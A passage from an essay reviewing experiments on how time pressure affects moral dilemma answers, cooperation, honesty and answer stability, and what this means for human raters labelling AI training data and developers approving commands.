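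Cova and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, repeated the digit experiment with 85 people. Greene now lists their result among those suggesting that utilitarian answers are not slower, which weakens the evidence for the only effect the original study found. Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2020) tested extreme time pressure rather than a moderate deadline. In four online experiments with 2,264 people, they put one group under this pressure and told them to think fast, and made the other group wait and told them to consider the case carefully. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, count this work among the studies that did not find the predicted pattern.

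Studies of mental load still disagree. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reviews several in which memorising dots or digits made people give fewer utilitarian answers. In its own first experiment, with 102 people, load made utilitarian answers more common in dilemmas about acting and had no effect in dilemmas about failing to act.

### The combined evidence

A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. The studies used deadlines and delays, cognitive load, instructions or puzzles meant to encourage or discourage reflection, and "ego depletion" (tiring people beforehand, for example by keeping them awake). The meta-analysis reports each result as an effect size, g, which is the difference between two group means in standard deviations. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small. A positive g means that reflection favoured utilitarian answers,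 which is what Greene predicted.

The pooled effect was 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (p = 0.057). If half of unhurried people approve of an action, an effect of this size means about 47% or 48% of hurried people would. At the top of the interval, about 45% would. The data are therefore consistent with a small average effect in Greene's direction, but not with a large one.

Even 0.06 may be too high, because researchers and journals may have left out unwelcome results. Small studies give erratic estimates, so a complete record should include some with large effects in each direction. Almost none of the small published studies show an effect opposite to Greene's prediction. The trim-and-fill method adds imaginary studies until the two sides balance. Here it added 17, which lowered the estimate to −0.02. The PET-PEESE method instead uses the relationship between effect size and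 precision to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave −0.11, which would mean that haste favours utilitarian answers. But PET-PEESE tends to overcorrect, so this is weak evidence for a reversal and better evidence that the true average is close to zero.

Theses and other work outside the journals point the same way. One of these, the Harvard master's thesis *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks* (Houston, 2010), reported four online experiments and found no interference with utilitarian judgment. However, this work provides only 12 effects, and their average is very uncertain.

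| Effects included | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| All, corrected by trim-and-fill | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| All, corrected by PET-PEESE | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 |
| Peer-reviewed work | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Other work | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.14 |
| Successful manipulation check | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Several manipulations combined | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |
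| Student samples | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| European samples | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 |

None of the four methods alone produced an average effect clearly different from zero. The effect appeared among students and among Europeans, who made up both of Suter and Hertwig's samples. Greene's theory doesn't explain why the effect would be limited to these groups, and an analysis that splits the data in this many ways will show effects in a few subgroups by chance.

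### Replies on the theory's behalf

There is limited evidence that the deadlines and distractions were too weak to stop people reasoning. The best support is the figure of 0.11 for studies whose manipulation checks succeeded, but it is not significantly larger than the figure for the remaining studies and is not corrected for missing results. The most common check tested only whether people answered faster. Combining several manipulations should also have produced the strongest effect, but the average effect was slightly opposite to the predicted direction. If the standard methods don't suppress reasoning, the studies that used them and agreed with Greene are not evidence for his theory either.

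Another reply is that researchers used the wrong dilemmas. Greene had recommended personal dilemmas on which people disagree, but studies that used only those found an average effect of 0.05, with an interval that includes zero. A deeper objection is that responses to an ordinary dilemma don't separate people who care a great deal about saving lives from people who aren't troubled by killing, since both would push the stranger.

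A method called process dissociation tries to separate the two. It adds cases in which the harm isn't worth it by either standard. Patil and colleagues give the example of sacrificing animals to develop a life-saving drug (an ordinary dilemma) or a skin cosmetic (an added case). Suppose that someone rejects the harm with probability c in the added cases and i in the ordinary ones. Then

U = c − i

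D = i / (1 − U)

where U measures how far her answers follow the balance of costs and benefits, and D how far they follow an objection to harm when that balance doesn't settle the matter. Take two people who each reject the harm in 40% of ordinary dilemmas. If the first rejects it in 90% of the added cases, she has U = 0.5 and D = 0.8. If the second rejects it in only 60% of them, he has U = 0.2 and D = 0.5. An ordinary study would treat them as identical.

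The meta-analysis found 12 usable studies of this kind, with 2,577 participants. Reflection raised U by 0.11 standard deviations on average, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.23. Even a clearer result would have been ambiguous, because random answers pull c and i towards 50% and narrow the gap between them. A person who became careless under load would therefore have a lower U even if her moral reasoning had not changed.

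Patil and colleagues defend the theory by comparing people instead of conditions. They tested whether people who reason better, or are more inclined to reason, give more utilitarian answers. The result was inconclusive with ordinary dilemmas. They used process dissociation in five further studies with 2,125 people, and measured reasoning in several ways, including questionnaires, puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and games that reward planning ahead. People who scored higher on these measures had a higher U on average, but D was not clearly related to reasoning.

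That is reasonable evidence that reasoning and utilitarian judgment go together, but as Patil and colleagues acknowledge, it is purely correlational. A habitual reasoner might approve of pushing the stranger within two seconds, and somebody who dislikes puzzles might think about it for an hour and still refuse. To predict how a deadline changes a rater's labels, we need to know how the same rater would answer with more time, which we can't learn by comparing different people.

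Reflection doesn't always favour the utilitarian answer. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments in which people asked to think about their reasons became more sensitive to moral rules. The effect did not depend on how long they took, so what they thought about seems to have mattered more than time.

Greene has since accepted that neither kind of answer is reliably faster, but he still distinguishes an emotional process from a more rational one. His main evidence comes from patients with brain damage. Those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have weakened emotional responses, give far more utilitarian answers than healthy people do, and those with damage to the hippocampus give far more deontological ones. *Dual processes and moral conflict* fits the revised view, since it found that load did not change people's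 sensitivity to the conflict between the two answers. People may think of both considerations quickly and take longer to decide between them.

The revised theory may well be correct, but it no longer predicts which way a hurried judgment will go, so we can't use it to determine whether rushed raters will make a chatbot too rule-bound.

### What an average near zero can hide

These experiments are good at detecting a shift that most people share, but poor at detecting anything else. Opposite shifts, like those of Chen and Krajbich's generous and selfish participants, would cancel out in the average. Detecting them requires two answers from the same person, but 86 of the 109 effects in the meta-analysis come from studies that compared separate groups of people.

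Noise is also hard to detect in these studies, because researchers often choose dilemmas that divide opinion about evenly. Hurried participants could have answered much less consistently than unhurried ones without changing the averages much.

Haste may affect judgments differently in different settings. The results in the meta-analysis varied about four times as much as sampling error alone would produce. Some of that variation must come from differences in method, but some may come from deadlines pushing people in opposite directions in different dilemmas, as they appeared to in Tinghög and colleagues' footbridge and lifeboat cases.

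Deadlines can also stop people from understanding the question. Suter and Hertwig reduced this problem by starting the clock after participants had read the dilemma, whereas Tinghög and colleagues gave participants 35 seconds to both read and decide. Poor comprehension is a nuisance when testing Greene's theory, because an answer to a misread dilemma doesn't show what someone's intuition about it would be. It may be the main danger in AI training, since a rater who has a minute to compare two long answers is likely to skip some of the text.

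Studies of these dilemmas may understate the harm haste does elsewhere. A trolley case takes about a hundred words, states every consequence with certainty, and leaves nothing to look up. Tinghög and colleagues suggest that people may already have rules for such cases, such as "don't do harm", because they did the important reasoning years earlier, as they grew up. If so, even a quick answer could reflect careful thought. But the rater with the tenancy question has probably never thought about tenancy law, and she has to find the legal mistake before she can weigh it. A deadline that didn't change a developer's view of the footbridge case could still keep her from noticing that a command deletes branches her colleagues are using.

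## Cooperation and honesty under time pressure

In 2012, David Rand, Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decide quickly are more generous with real money. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of their experiments in 21 laboratories. The effect appeared only when the analysis left out everyone who had broken the time limits. A company that discards AI training labels according to how long they took can create the same kind of false effect.

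### A game in which giving costs money

In the public goods game, four strangers each receive $4 and privately decide how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among the four. If a player contributes c dollars and all four together contribute C, she ends up with

4 − c + C/2

Each dollar a player contributes returns 50 cents to her and gives 50 cents to each of the other three. If all four contribute everything, each leaves with $8. If three contribute everything and the fourth keeps her $4, the fourth leaves with $10 and the others with $6 each. A player always earns most by contributing nothing, but if everyone does that, they all leave with $4. They play once and anonymously, so nobody can repay a generous player or punish a selfish one.

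Rand explains quick generosity with the social heuristics hypothesis. In everyday life, people deal with the same neighbours and colleagues repeatedly, and helping them usually benefits the helper, so people form a habit of cooperating. They follow this habit in the laboratory too, although they would realise if they thought for a moment that cooperating there costs them money. A deadline should therefore raise contributions on average.

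In the 2012 experiment, some students had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Among students who kept to these limits, the hurried ones contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money. But that comparison excludes about half of the hurried students, who missed the deadline. With everyone included, hurried students contributed 49.4% and delayed students 40.8%. This difference of 8.6 points has a 95% interval from −1.8 to 19.0, so it could have been chance. It became statistically significant, however, when Rand and colleagues added data from a similar online experiment.

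### What 21 laboratories found

The replication involved 3,596 people, recruited mainly from student subject pools in 12 countries. Rand helped design it, and each laboratory registered its plans in advance. The main analysis was intention-to-treat, which keeps everyone in their assigned group, including those who didn't follow the instructions.

| Difference in contributions (hurried minus delayed) | Original | Replication |
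|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.31 points | 10.37 points |

The interval around −0.37 ran from −2.60 to 1.86. Individual laboratories found differences between −9.4 and 7.9 points, about as much variation as chance would produce. Leaving out people who had played similar games before, or who had misunderstood this one, did not restore the effect.

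In the time-pressure group, 65.9% of people missed the deadline, while 7.5% of the delayed group answered too early. Most of those who missed the deadline still hurried. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the time-pressure group took between 11.5 and 15.3 seconds on average, and the delayed group took between 22 and 34. The deadline roughly halved the time people took but left their average contribution almost unchanged.

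### How dropping slow people creates a difference

Suppose a deadline has no effect on how much anyone gives. In this invented example, each group has 30 quick deciders, who need 8 seconds and give $2.80 of their $4, and 60 slow deciders, who need 14 seconds and give $2.20.

| Group | 30 quick deciders | 60 slow deciders | Average, everyone | Average, rule-keepers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer within 10 seconds | Give $2.80, in time | Give $2.20, too late | $2.40 | $2.80 |
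| Must wait 10 seconds | Give $2.80, after waiting | Give $2.20, after waiting | $2.40 | $2.40 |

When everyone is included, both groups give an average of $2.40. Excluding the people who broke the rules removes 60 slow deciders from the hurried group and raises its average to $2.80. The delayed group loses nobody, because quick deciders can wait, so its average stays at $2.40. The 40-cent difference, which is 10% of each person's money, comes entirely from the exclusions and not from haste.

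If a fraction m of the hurried group misses the deadline, and quick deciders give d points more than slow ones, dropping the latecomers creates a false effect of m × d points. In the replication, two-thirds of the hurried group missed the deadline, so a gap of about 15 points between quick and slow deciders would create a false effect of about 10 points, which is nearly all of the difference between the two analyses. Such a gap is plausible, since Rand and colleagues had themselves found that faster deciders tended to contribute more.

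The same thing happened in real data from the University of Copenhagen. With everyone included, hurried participants gave 53.5% of their money on average and delayed participants gave 61.0%. Among those who kept to the time limits, the averages were 73.3% and 60.0%, so the effect reversed. These averages imply that the 65 hurried participants who missed the deadline gave about 41%. The nine delayed participants who answered too soon gave about 72%, almost the same as the hurried participants who met the deadline. Nine people is a very small sample, but we would expect this result if quick deciders were generous with or without a deadline.

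An intention-to-treat analysis can also miss a real effect if too few people follow the instructions. The deadline raised the share of people answering within 10 seconds from 7.5% to 34.1%, an increase of 26.6 percentage points. If answering that fast raised a person's contribution by e points, and the deadline had no other effect, the overall difference would be 0.266 × e. The top of the replication's interval, 1.86, would then correspond to an e of about 7. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate effect on people who answered within 10 seconds because of the deadline, but not with an effect of 10 or 15 points.

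Bouwmeester and colleagues add that the 10-point difference could reflect a real effect of haste only if the deadline made the people who missed it more deliberative than people who were told to stop and think. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it happens.

### Discarding labels by completion time

A company collecting preference labels might discard any comparison that took less than five seconds, because hardly anyone could read both answers in that time. This removes careless clicks, but also comparisons by fast readers and raters with strong tastes, and those in which one answer is plainly better.

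Suppose half of the raters are quick and choose the shorter answer 70% of the time, while the slower half choose it 50% of the time. If each half supplies the same number of labels, the shorter answer wins 60% of comparisons before the company filters out the quick raters' labels and 50% afterwards. No rater has changed her mind, though the company might conclude that careful raters don't mind how long an answer is. Filtering has also removed from the reward model a preference that the quick raters might well have defended on reflection.

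Discarding slow labels biases the data in the other direction. A platform that closes unfinished tasks after a fixed time discards slow labels even if no one meant to filter them. Dropping raters who contradict themselves also changes whose preferences are counted.

To measure how haste affects its labels, a company would need to assign time limits at random and compare everyone in each group, including those who broke the limit. If it only wants to know whether the fast labels are careless, it can test the quick raters on easy pairs. Removing the labels of those who get these pairs wrong may be worthwhile, even though it changes whose preferences count.

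### How much of the effect survives

Rand accepts that many people in these experiments missed the deadline or misunderstood the game, but he thinks these problems have hidden a real effect. *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (Rand, 2019) combined 91 experiments on games in which keeping the money always pays best. To encourage intuition, the experimenters used deadlines, cognitive load, tiring tasks, memories of past intuitive decisions, and instructions to rely on emotion. With everyone included, people in the more intuitive conditions cooperated 3.1 points more.

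A 2020 meta-analysis of 82 experiments, with about 29,000 people, found a smaller effect of 2.2 points, most of which came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. That instruction raised cooperation by about 15 points. Deadlines raised it by only 0.6, which is not clearly different from zero. Without the six experiments, the overall effect fell to 1 point (p = 0.08), and the results varied much less between experiments.

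Telling people to follow their hearts may make them more intuitive, but it may also suggest that the experimenter hopes they will be nice, which a deadline does not. Rand's theory also doesn't explain why emotional instructions should work when deadlines and mental load don't. If an AI company tells its raters to "go with your gut", they might likewise take this as a hint about which answers to prefer, and their labels could shift even if they worked no faster.

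Rand still found an effect of 1.6 points (p = 0.009) after excluding the emotion experiments from his own data, and he counts this as support for his theory. The two estimates are fairly close despite the argument over them. On a $4 stake, 1.6 points is about 6 cents and 1 point is 4 cents. An experiment would need roughly 50,000 participants to detect a 1-point effect reliably. The 2020 analysis also found no clear tendency for experiments with better compliance to produce larger effects, which counts against Rand's explanation of the null results.

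In experiments on giving without any prospect of return, the average effect of promoting intuition is even closer to zero. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined 60 experiments in which 12,574 people divided money between themselves and another participant or a charity. Promoting intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.070 to 0.041. It significantly reduced giving in eight experiments, significantly increased it in five, and had no clear effect in the other 47.

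An average like this could hide opposite effects in different people, as with Chen and Krajbich's generous and selfish participants. An earlier meta-analysis had suggested that intuition made women but not men more generous. With more data, Fromell and colleagues estimated a slightly negative effect for both, with no significant difference between them. The size of the stakes didn't explain the results either, and the evidence was mixed on whether it mattered if the game involved giving or taking money.

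Fromell and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to detect a conflict between intuition and reflection, whether a person's first impulse is to give or to keep. Settling such a conflict should take willpower, so choosing between her own interest and someone else's should leave her with less of it for a later task. They found no sign of this. However, the test assumes that willpower runs down with use, which many psychologists now doubt. Comparing men with women, or one experiment with another, also can't detect a split between generous and selfish people if every experiment contains a similar mix of the two. This work therefore makes some explanations of the zero average less likely, but it doesn't overturn Chen and Krajbich's result.

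### Lying about a die

Researchers have had a similar dispute over honesty. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, had students roll a die under a paper cup, look at it through a small hole, and report the number. They earned more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody else could see the die, so the researchers couldn't identify individual liars, but honest reports should average about 3.5.

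In the first experiment, students rolled a die three times and had to report the first roll. Those with a 20-second limit reported 4.56 on average, and those without a limit reported 3.87. In the second, students rolled once. Those with an 8-second limit reported 4.38 on average, and those without a limit reported 3.42, about what honest students would report. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to take the money, and that with time to think, they lie only if they can excuse it to themselves, for example because a six really did come up on the second roll.

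The researchers also excluded people who missed the deadline, but there were only four in the first experiment and two in the second. Even if both people excluded from the second experiment had reported a one, the average in the hurried group would still have been about 4.2, so exclusions don't explain that result. A bigger weakness is that each analysis included only 72 students.

*Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen et al., 2020) reports two replications of the second experiment, with 428 and 297 people. Time pressure did not increase cheating in either. The data from the first were 16 times as likely if the deadline made no difference as under the alternative tested, and the data from the second were nearly 10 times as likely. The first replication tested people in large groups, unlike the original, but the second used small groups, so group size probably doesn't explain the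 failure to replicate.

### Who loses by the lie

Other experiments had found that time pressure makes people more honest. Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, proposed that whether it makes people more or less honest depends on who is harmed. In their account, taking extra money from a research budget hurts nobody in particular, so nothing opposes the selfish impulse. When another participant would lose the money, an equally quick reluctance to hurt someone may cancel that impulse.

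A meta-analysis of 73 studies with 12,711 people found that promoting intuition raised the odds of lying by 46% when the victim was abstract, such as a research budget. If 30% of people would otherwise lie, about 39% would lie with intuition promoted. When the victim was a specific person, promoting intuition made almost no difference. This pattern could matter for AI training. A rater who says she has read both answers when she has only skimmed them saves time and harms a company's dataset, which is a very abstract victim.

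However, only 16 of the 73 studies had a specific victim, and the difference between the two kinds of study was borderline significant (p = 0.052). The pattern was stronger in the seven most precise studies, with more lying when the victim was abstract and less when it was a specific person. But the four of these studies that had a specific victim all came from Valerio Capraro and his collaborators, so those four may share features that other studies lack.

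The studies also provide little evidence about deadlines in particular. Only 14 of the 73 used time pressure, while 30 tried to tire people or otherwise weaken their self-control, a method based on the same doubtful idea about willpower as Fromell and colleagues' experiment.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation directly in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, in which 764 people in China played an online version of the die game. Participants rolled three times and reported the first roll, either within 13 seconds or at their own pace. Some were told that they were sharing 7 yuan with another player, who would get less if they reported a higher roll. The other player didn't exist. The software recorded the real rolls, so the researchers could identify every lie.

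| Share who cheated | 13-second limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another player loses money | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| No other player loses money | 23.0% | 20.4% |

The deadline had no clear effect with either kind of victim. People also cheated more when another player stood to lose, perhaps because sharing a fixed sum felt like a contest. This fits poorly with *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2019), a broader review which concludes that intuition leads people to protect themselves and to avoid harming others, especially when doing harm is risky. However, online players who suspect that the other player is invented may not feel that they are harming anyone.

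In an unplanned analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that people who cared strongly about being moral cheated more under the deadline. This was one of ten interactions they tested, and it was only just significant (p = 0.046), so it may well be due to chance.

The deadline was also fairly mild. People with a deadline took 10.4 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for those without one. About a third of the 1,151 people recruited were left out of the analysis, mostly because their data were missing or they didn't finish. If the deadline made some kinds of people more likely to drop out than others, these losses could have hidden a real effect.

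## First answers compared with second answers

In *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021) asked nearly 750 people to make the same choices about money twice, first in a hurry and then with time to reconsider. People changed about one answer in six. They became more selfish about as often as they became more generous, so the overall share of selfish answers moved by less than one percentage point. An experiment that compared a hurried group with an unhurried one would have missed almost all of these changes.

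### How the two-response design works

In the first of their seven studies, 112 Hungarian students played the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Each student repeatedly chose between a nearly equal split of 100 points, such as 51 for herself and 49 for a stranger, and a more selfish one, such as 61 and 39. Each point was worth about a cent.

To set the deadline, Bago and colleagues asked six other people to read the choices and click at random. This took them 3.4 seconds on average, so the students got 4 seconds, enough to read a choice but not to think much about it. As a memory task, students also saw a grid with four crosses before each choice and had to pick out the same pattern from four options after answering. Then the choice reappeared, with no memory task and no time limit, and they answered again. Either answer could determine what they were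 paid, so they had reason to take both seriously.

The researchers discarded a pair of answers if the student missed the deadline or picked the wrong pattern in the memory task. Exclusions like these created a false effect in the cooperation experiments, but they can't do so here because the researchers discarded the first and second answers together. The share of changed answers could still be wrong if students failed mostly on the hard choices. Restoring the pairs with memory errors raises that share only from 16.9% to 17.4% across the seven studies, but the researchers did not record late answers, so those pairs can't be restored.

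A bigger worry is that people may repeat their first answer to look consistent. To test this, Bago and colleagues gave the same choices to 82 other students, who answered only once and without a deadline. These students made the selfish choice 43.4% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the second answers in the main study, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.19). The researchers found similarly small gaps in two other games and concluded that a wish to be consistent could not explain why so few answers changed.

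This check is weaker than it looks because it compares averages. If every student in the main study had repeated her first answer, 52.8% of the second answers would have been selfish, instead of 50.4%. A comparison with another group of 82 students would be unlikely to detect that difference. More than one in six people may therefore change their minds if they feel free to.

The deadline also made little difference to speed in this game. Students who answered once with no limit took 2.5 seconds on average, and those under pressure took 2.0, so many of the unhurried answers were probably not carefully considered. The difference was larger in a public goods game, where people took 6.9 seconds without a deadline and 2.9 with one. In the last four studies, the researchers made everyone wait 10 seconds before answering a second time.

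### How many answers changed

In the first study, students switched from the selfish choice to the generous one in 10.0% of pairs and from generous to selfish in 7.6%. The 10.0% figure comes from the supplementary table. The article's main text mistakenly gives 8.8%, which is the average for all seven studies and would make the four possible outcomes add up to only 98.8%.

The other studies included the ultimatum game, in which a player receives an unequal offer and can accept or refuse it. If the player refuses, both players get nothing. Bago and colleagues count accepting as selfish, because refusing means giving up money to punish unfairness.

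| Study and game | Deadline | Answers changed | Selfish, first answer | Selfish, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dictator | 4 seconds | 17.6% | 52.8% | 50.4% |
| 2. Ultimatum | 3 seconds | 14.4% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| 3. Public goods | 6 seconds | 16.7% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| 4. Dictator | 4 seconds | 11.9% | 45.7% | 44.2% |
| 5. Dictator | 2 seconds | 17.3% | 63.3% | 56.8% |
| 6. Ultimatum | 2 seconds | 14.5% | 59.2% | 51.0% |
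| 7. Public goods | 3 seconds | 25.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |
| All seven | | 16.9% | 53.9% | 53.2% |

Time to think made people slightly more generous in all three dictator studies and more selfish in both public goods studies. Rand's theory of habitual cooperation predicts the public goods result. In the ultimatum game, people became more willing to accept unfair offers in one study and less willing in the other. The later of those two studies used a shorter deadline, a harder memory task, a compulsory wait and adults recruited online. The overall average therefore doesn't show shifts of up to 8 points within single games, or the changes individuals made.

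The hurried answers were not mostly guesses. Half the choices in each study were control questions, in which one option was better for the player and also fairer or better for the group. In the first study, students chose that option 77.0% of the time when hurried and 78.5% when unhurried. Some of their other answers may have been careless, but the deadline caused little of that carelessness.

### What this means for labels and approvals

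If a company collected 1,000 hurried preference labels from raters who behaved like the players in these studies, 539 labels would favour one kind of answer, compared with 532 after reflection. Reflection would change 169 of the labels, but it would hardly affect a reward model that learned only the overall rate.

But a reward model also learns which features of a question go with which choice. If the labels came from all three games, the model could learn the hurried rate for each game, including the 7-point error in the last public goods study. The company can rely on changes cancelling out only if they cancel within each type of question. The changes also have to cancel across people, so this doesn't help a system that learns a single user's preferences.

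It also doesn't help a developer who approves commands by herself. If her approvals were as changeable as these choices, she would decide about one in six differently on a second look. The true figure is probably much lower for routine commands, since most are plainly harmless, but it could be higher for ambiguous ones.

Asking people how hard a decision was may be an easy way to find the doubtful cases. In the first four studies, players rated the difficulty of each decision on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the first decision about 9 points harder when they later changed their answer. Bago and colleagues suggest that people change their minds mainly when two quick reactions are about equally strong. In the drift-diffusion model, this corresponds to evidence that barely favours either option. A company could ask its raters how hard they found each comparison and send back only the hard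 ones.

### Second answers to dilemmas and puzzles

Greene's original theory predicts that people who approve of sacrificing one person to save five will usually have rejected the idea at first, then corrected themselves. Bago and De Neys tested this in four studies using the two-response design and concluded that the theory needed revising (*The intuitive greater good*, 2019). People who gave the utilitarian answer after reflection had typically already given it under pressure, according to De Neys's summary of the results in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023).

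Similarly, most people who solve puzzles such as the bat and ball problem with unlimited time also get the right answer in their first, hurried attempt. De Neys also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which limits on people's time or attention cut accuracy on a wide range of reasoning problems from 62% to 52%. These limits caused mistakes, but far fewer than if every correct answer had needed slow thought.

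De Neys accepts that people may still deliberate briefly before a two-second deadline, because the theory doesn't specify how long deliberation takes. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to separate intuition from deliberation. It matters less to an AI company, which needs to know how a rater's quick answer compares with her later one, whether or not she deliberated before the first.

### How often people change their minds without a deadline

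Some answers would have changed even if nobody had been rushed. Helzer and colleagues, in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), had 122 adults judge moral dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66, where 1 would mean that one session's averages perfectly predicted the other's.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found the same correlation with 288 people and six dilemmas. Participants rated each action from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), and again about a week later. In 14% of cases they switched from approving to disapproving or the reverse, and just over half of the participants did so on at least one dilemma. Those who switched moved by 3.6 points on average, which means few of them stayed near the middle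 of the scale.

When 241 of the participants returned for a third session, those who had already reversed a judgment were much more likely to reverse it again. We would expect the new judgments to last if participants had found good reasons to change them. About 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their minds. They accounted for about 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions, little more than their share of the sample. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that reasons explain only a small part of the instability.

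People are also inconsistent about choices closer to the ones AI developers collect. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Some pairs of patients came up repeatedly over as many as ten sessions, with the details in a different order. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, participants departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on controversial pairs, compared with 1% or less on pairs where almost everyone agreed. Two answers from one person to the same controversial pair would therefore differ about a fifth of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found instability rates of 6% to 20%.

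Rushing does not seem to have caused this. In Boerstler and colleagues' experiment, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6 for their other answers. Answers that took at least 9 seconds were 92% consistent, compared with 93% for all answers. A company that discarded quick labels like these would have lost a lot of data without making the rest more consistent. However, these people chose their own pace, so a deadline might still have made their answers worse.

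Subtracting these figures from the 17% in Bago and colleagues' games would be wrong, because the tasks differ and people remember an answer from a few seconds ago better than one from last week. But the drift-diffusion model gives an idea of how much the baseline matters. In the earlier example, a rater picks the option she really prefers 73% of the time when hurried and 88% when unhurried. If she answers afresh each time, a hurried answer and an unhurried one will differ 32% of the time. Two unhurried answers will differ 21% of the time, so about two-thirds of the changes would have happened without any haste.

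To measure the effect of haste, an experiment needs a comparison group whose first answer is also unhurried. A third answer would also help show whether the changes are pure noise. If they are, then when the first two answers differ, the third is equally likely to match either. In the example, an unhurried third answer would match the second about 68% of the time, because the second more often matches what the rater wants.

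### Whether the second answer deserves more trust

The best argument for the second answer is that people use the extra time to correct mistakes, as they do with puzzles. Rawls's reflective equilibrium also depends on people revising their first judgments. However, De Neys (2020) warns in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* against assuming that slow thinking is correct by definition.

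Later answers can also differ for bad reasons. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. An AI system should follow their later choices if they had worked out what mattered to them, but not if they were tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices can't show which explanation is right, so researchers would have to ask people for their reasons.

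In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgments come mostly from quick intuitions, and that people then reason to justify them. If he is right, it means little that 83% of the answers in Bago and colleagues' games survived reflection, because the players may only have looked for ways to defend them. His theory still gives no reason to trust the first answer over the second. If people reason only to defend their first answer, they will not change it, so a changed answer must have come from something other than self-justification. Haidt also thought that other people's arguments change minds more often than private reflection does. A company that wants considered labels might therefore get more from having two raters discuss a hard case than from giving one rater more time.

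In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler claimed that reflection can make judgments worse. They had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams agreed fairly well with those of expert tasters (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratings of students who first wrote down their reasons hardly agreed with them (0.11). Wilson and Schooler argued that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words.

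This evidence is about having to give reasons, not having more time. It also comes from a task in which one taste gives nearly all the relevant information. The rater with the tenancy question, by contrast, needs time to find the legal mistake. But if her employer requires a written justification for every label, she may start to favour qualities that are easy to describe, such as length or clear headings.

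So the value of a second answer depends largely on whether the person learns anything before giving it. The players in the money games had nothing to look up, and Bago and colleagues limit their conclusions to choices of that kind. They note that facts about the other player, such as her reputation, might well change people's decisions. A developer has better grounds for her second answer than for her first if she uses an extra minute to check which branches a command will delete, but she may not if she only rereads the prompt.

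An expert's first answer can also be good enough. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make decisions, tried to resolve their disagreements in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that quick expert judgments are trustworthy under two conditions. The situation must offer regular cues to what is going on, and the expert must have had enough practice, with clear feedback, to learn those cues. Confidence is not enough, because people can feel confident when neither condition holds.

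An emergency doctor judging chest pain partly meets these conditions. Tests soon tell her about the patients she admits, though she may never hear what happened to those she sent home. A rater comparing chatbot answers seldom finds out whether she chose well. A developer approving commands sees plenty of harmless ones but hardly any harmful ones, and the damage from a bad approval may not appear for days. The rater's and developer's quick judgments therefore deserve less trust than the doctor's, but their slow judgments suffer from the same lack of feedback. A rater who has never learned what good tenancy advice looks like needs a reliable source to check against more than she needs another five minutes.

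Just asking people to confirm a decision probably has little effect. In the larger kidney experiment, a window appeared after every choice, showing participants which patient was about to get the kidney and letting them go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, even on the controversial pairs, where they went against their own usual answer six or more times as often.

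## How stable the judgments in AI feedback data are

People paid to rate chatbot answers usually get minutes per task, while deadlines in psychology experiments often allow only seconds. But the raters have much more to read than a trolley dilemma, and some lose pay if they run over. Their ratings of the same material can also change a good deal from one occasion to the next. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the deadlines cause this instability.

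### How long raters get

In 2025, AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Some rated chatbot answers, while others rated search results or checked videos. Employers set an average time per task for 69% of the workers, and more than half of this group said the time was often too short to do the work accurately. About a third said they skipped tasks or passed them on every week for this reason.

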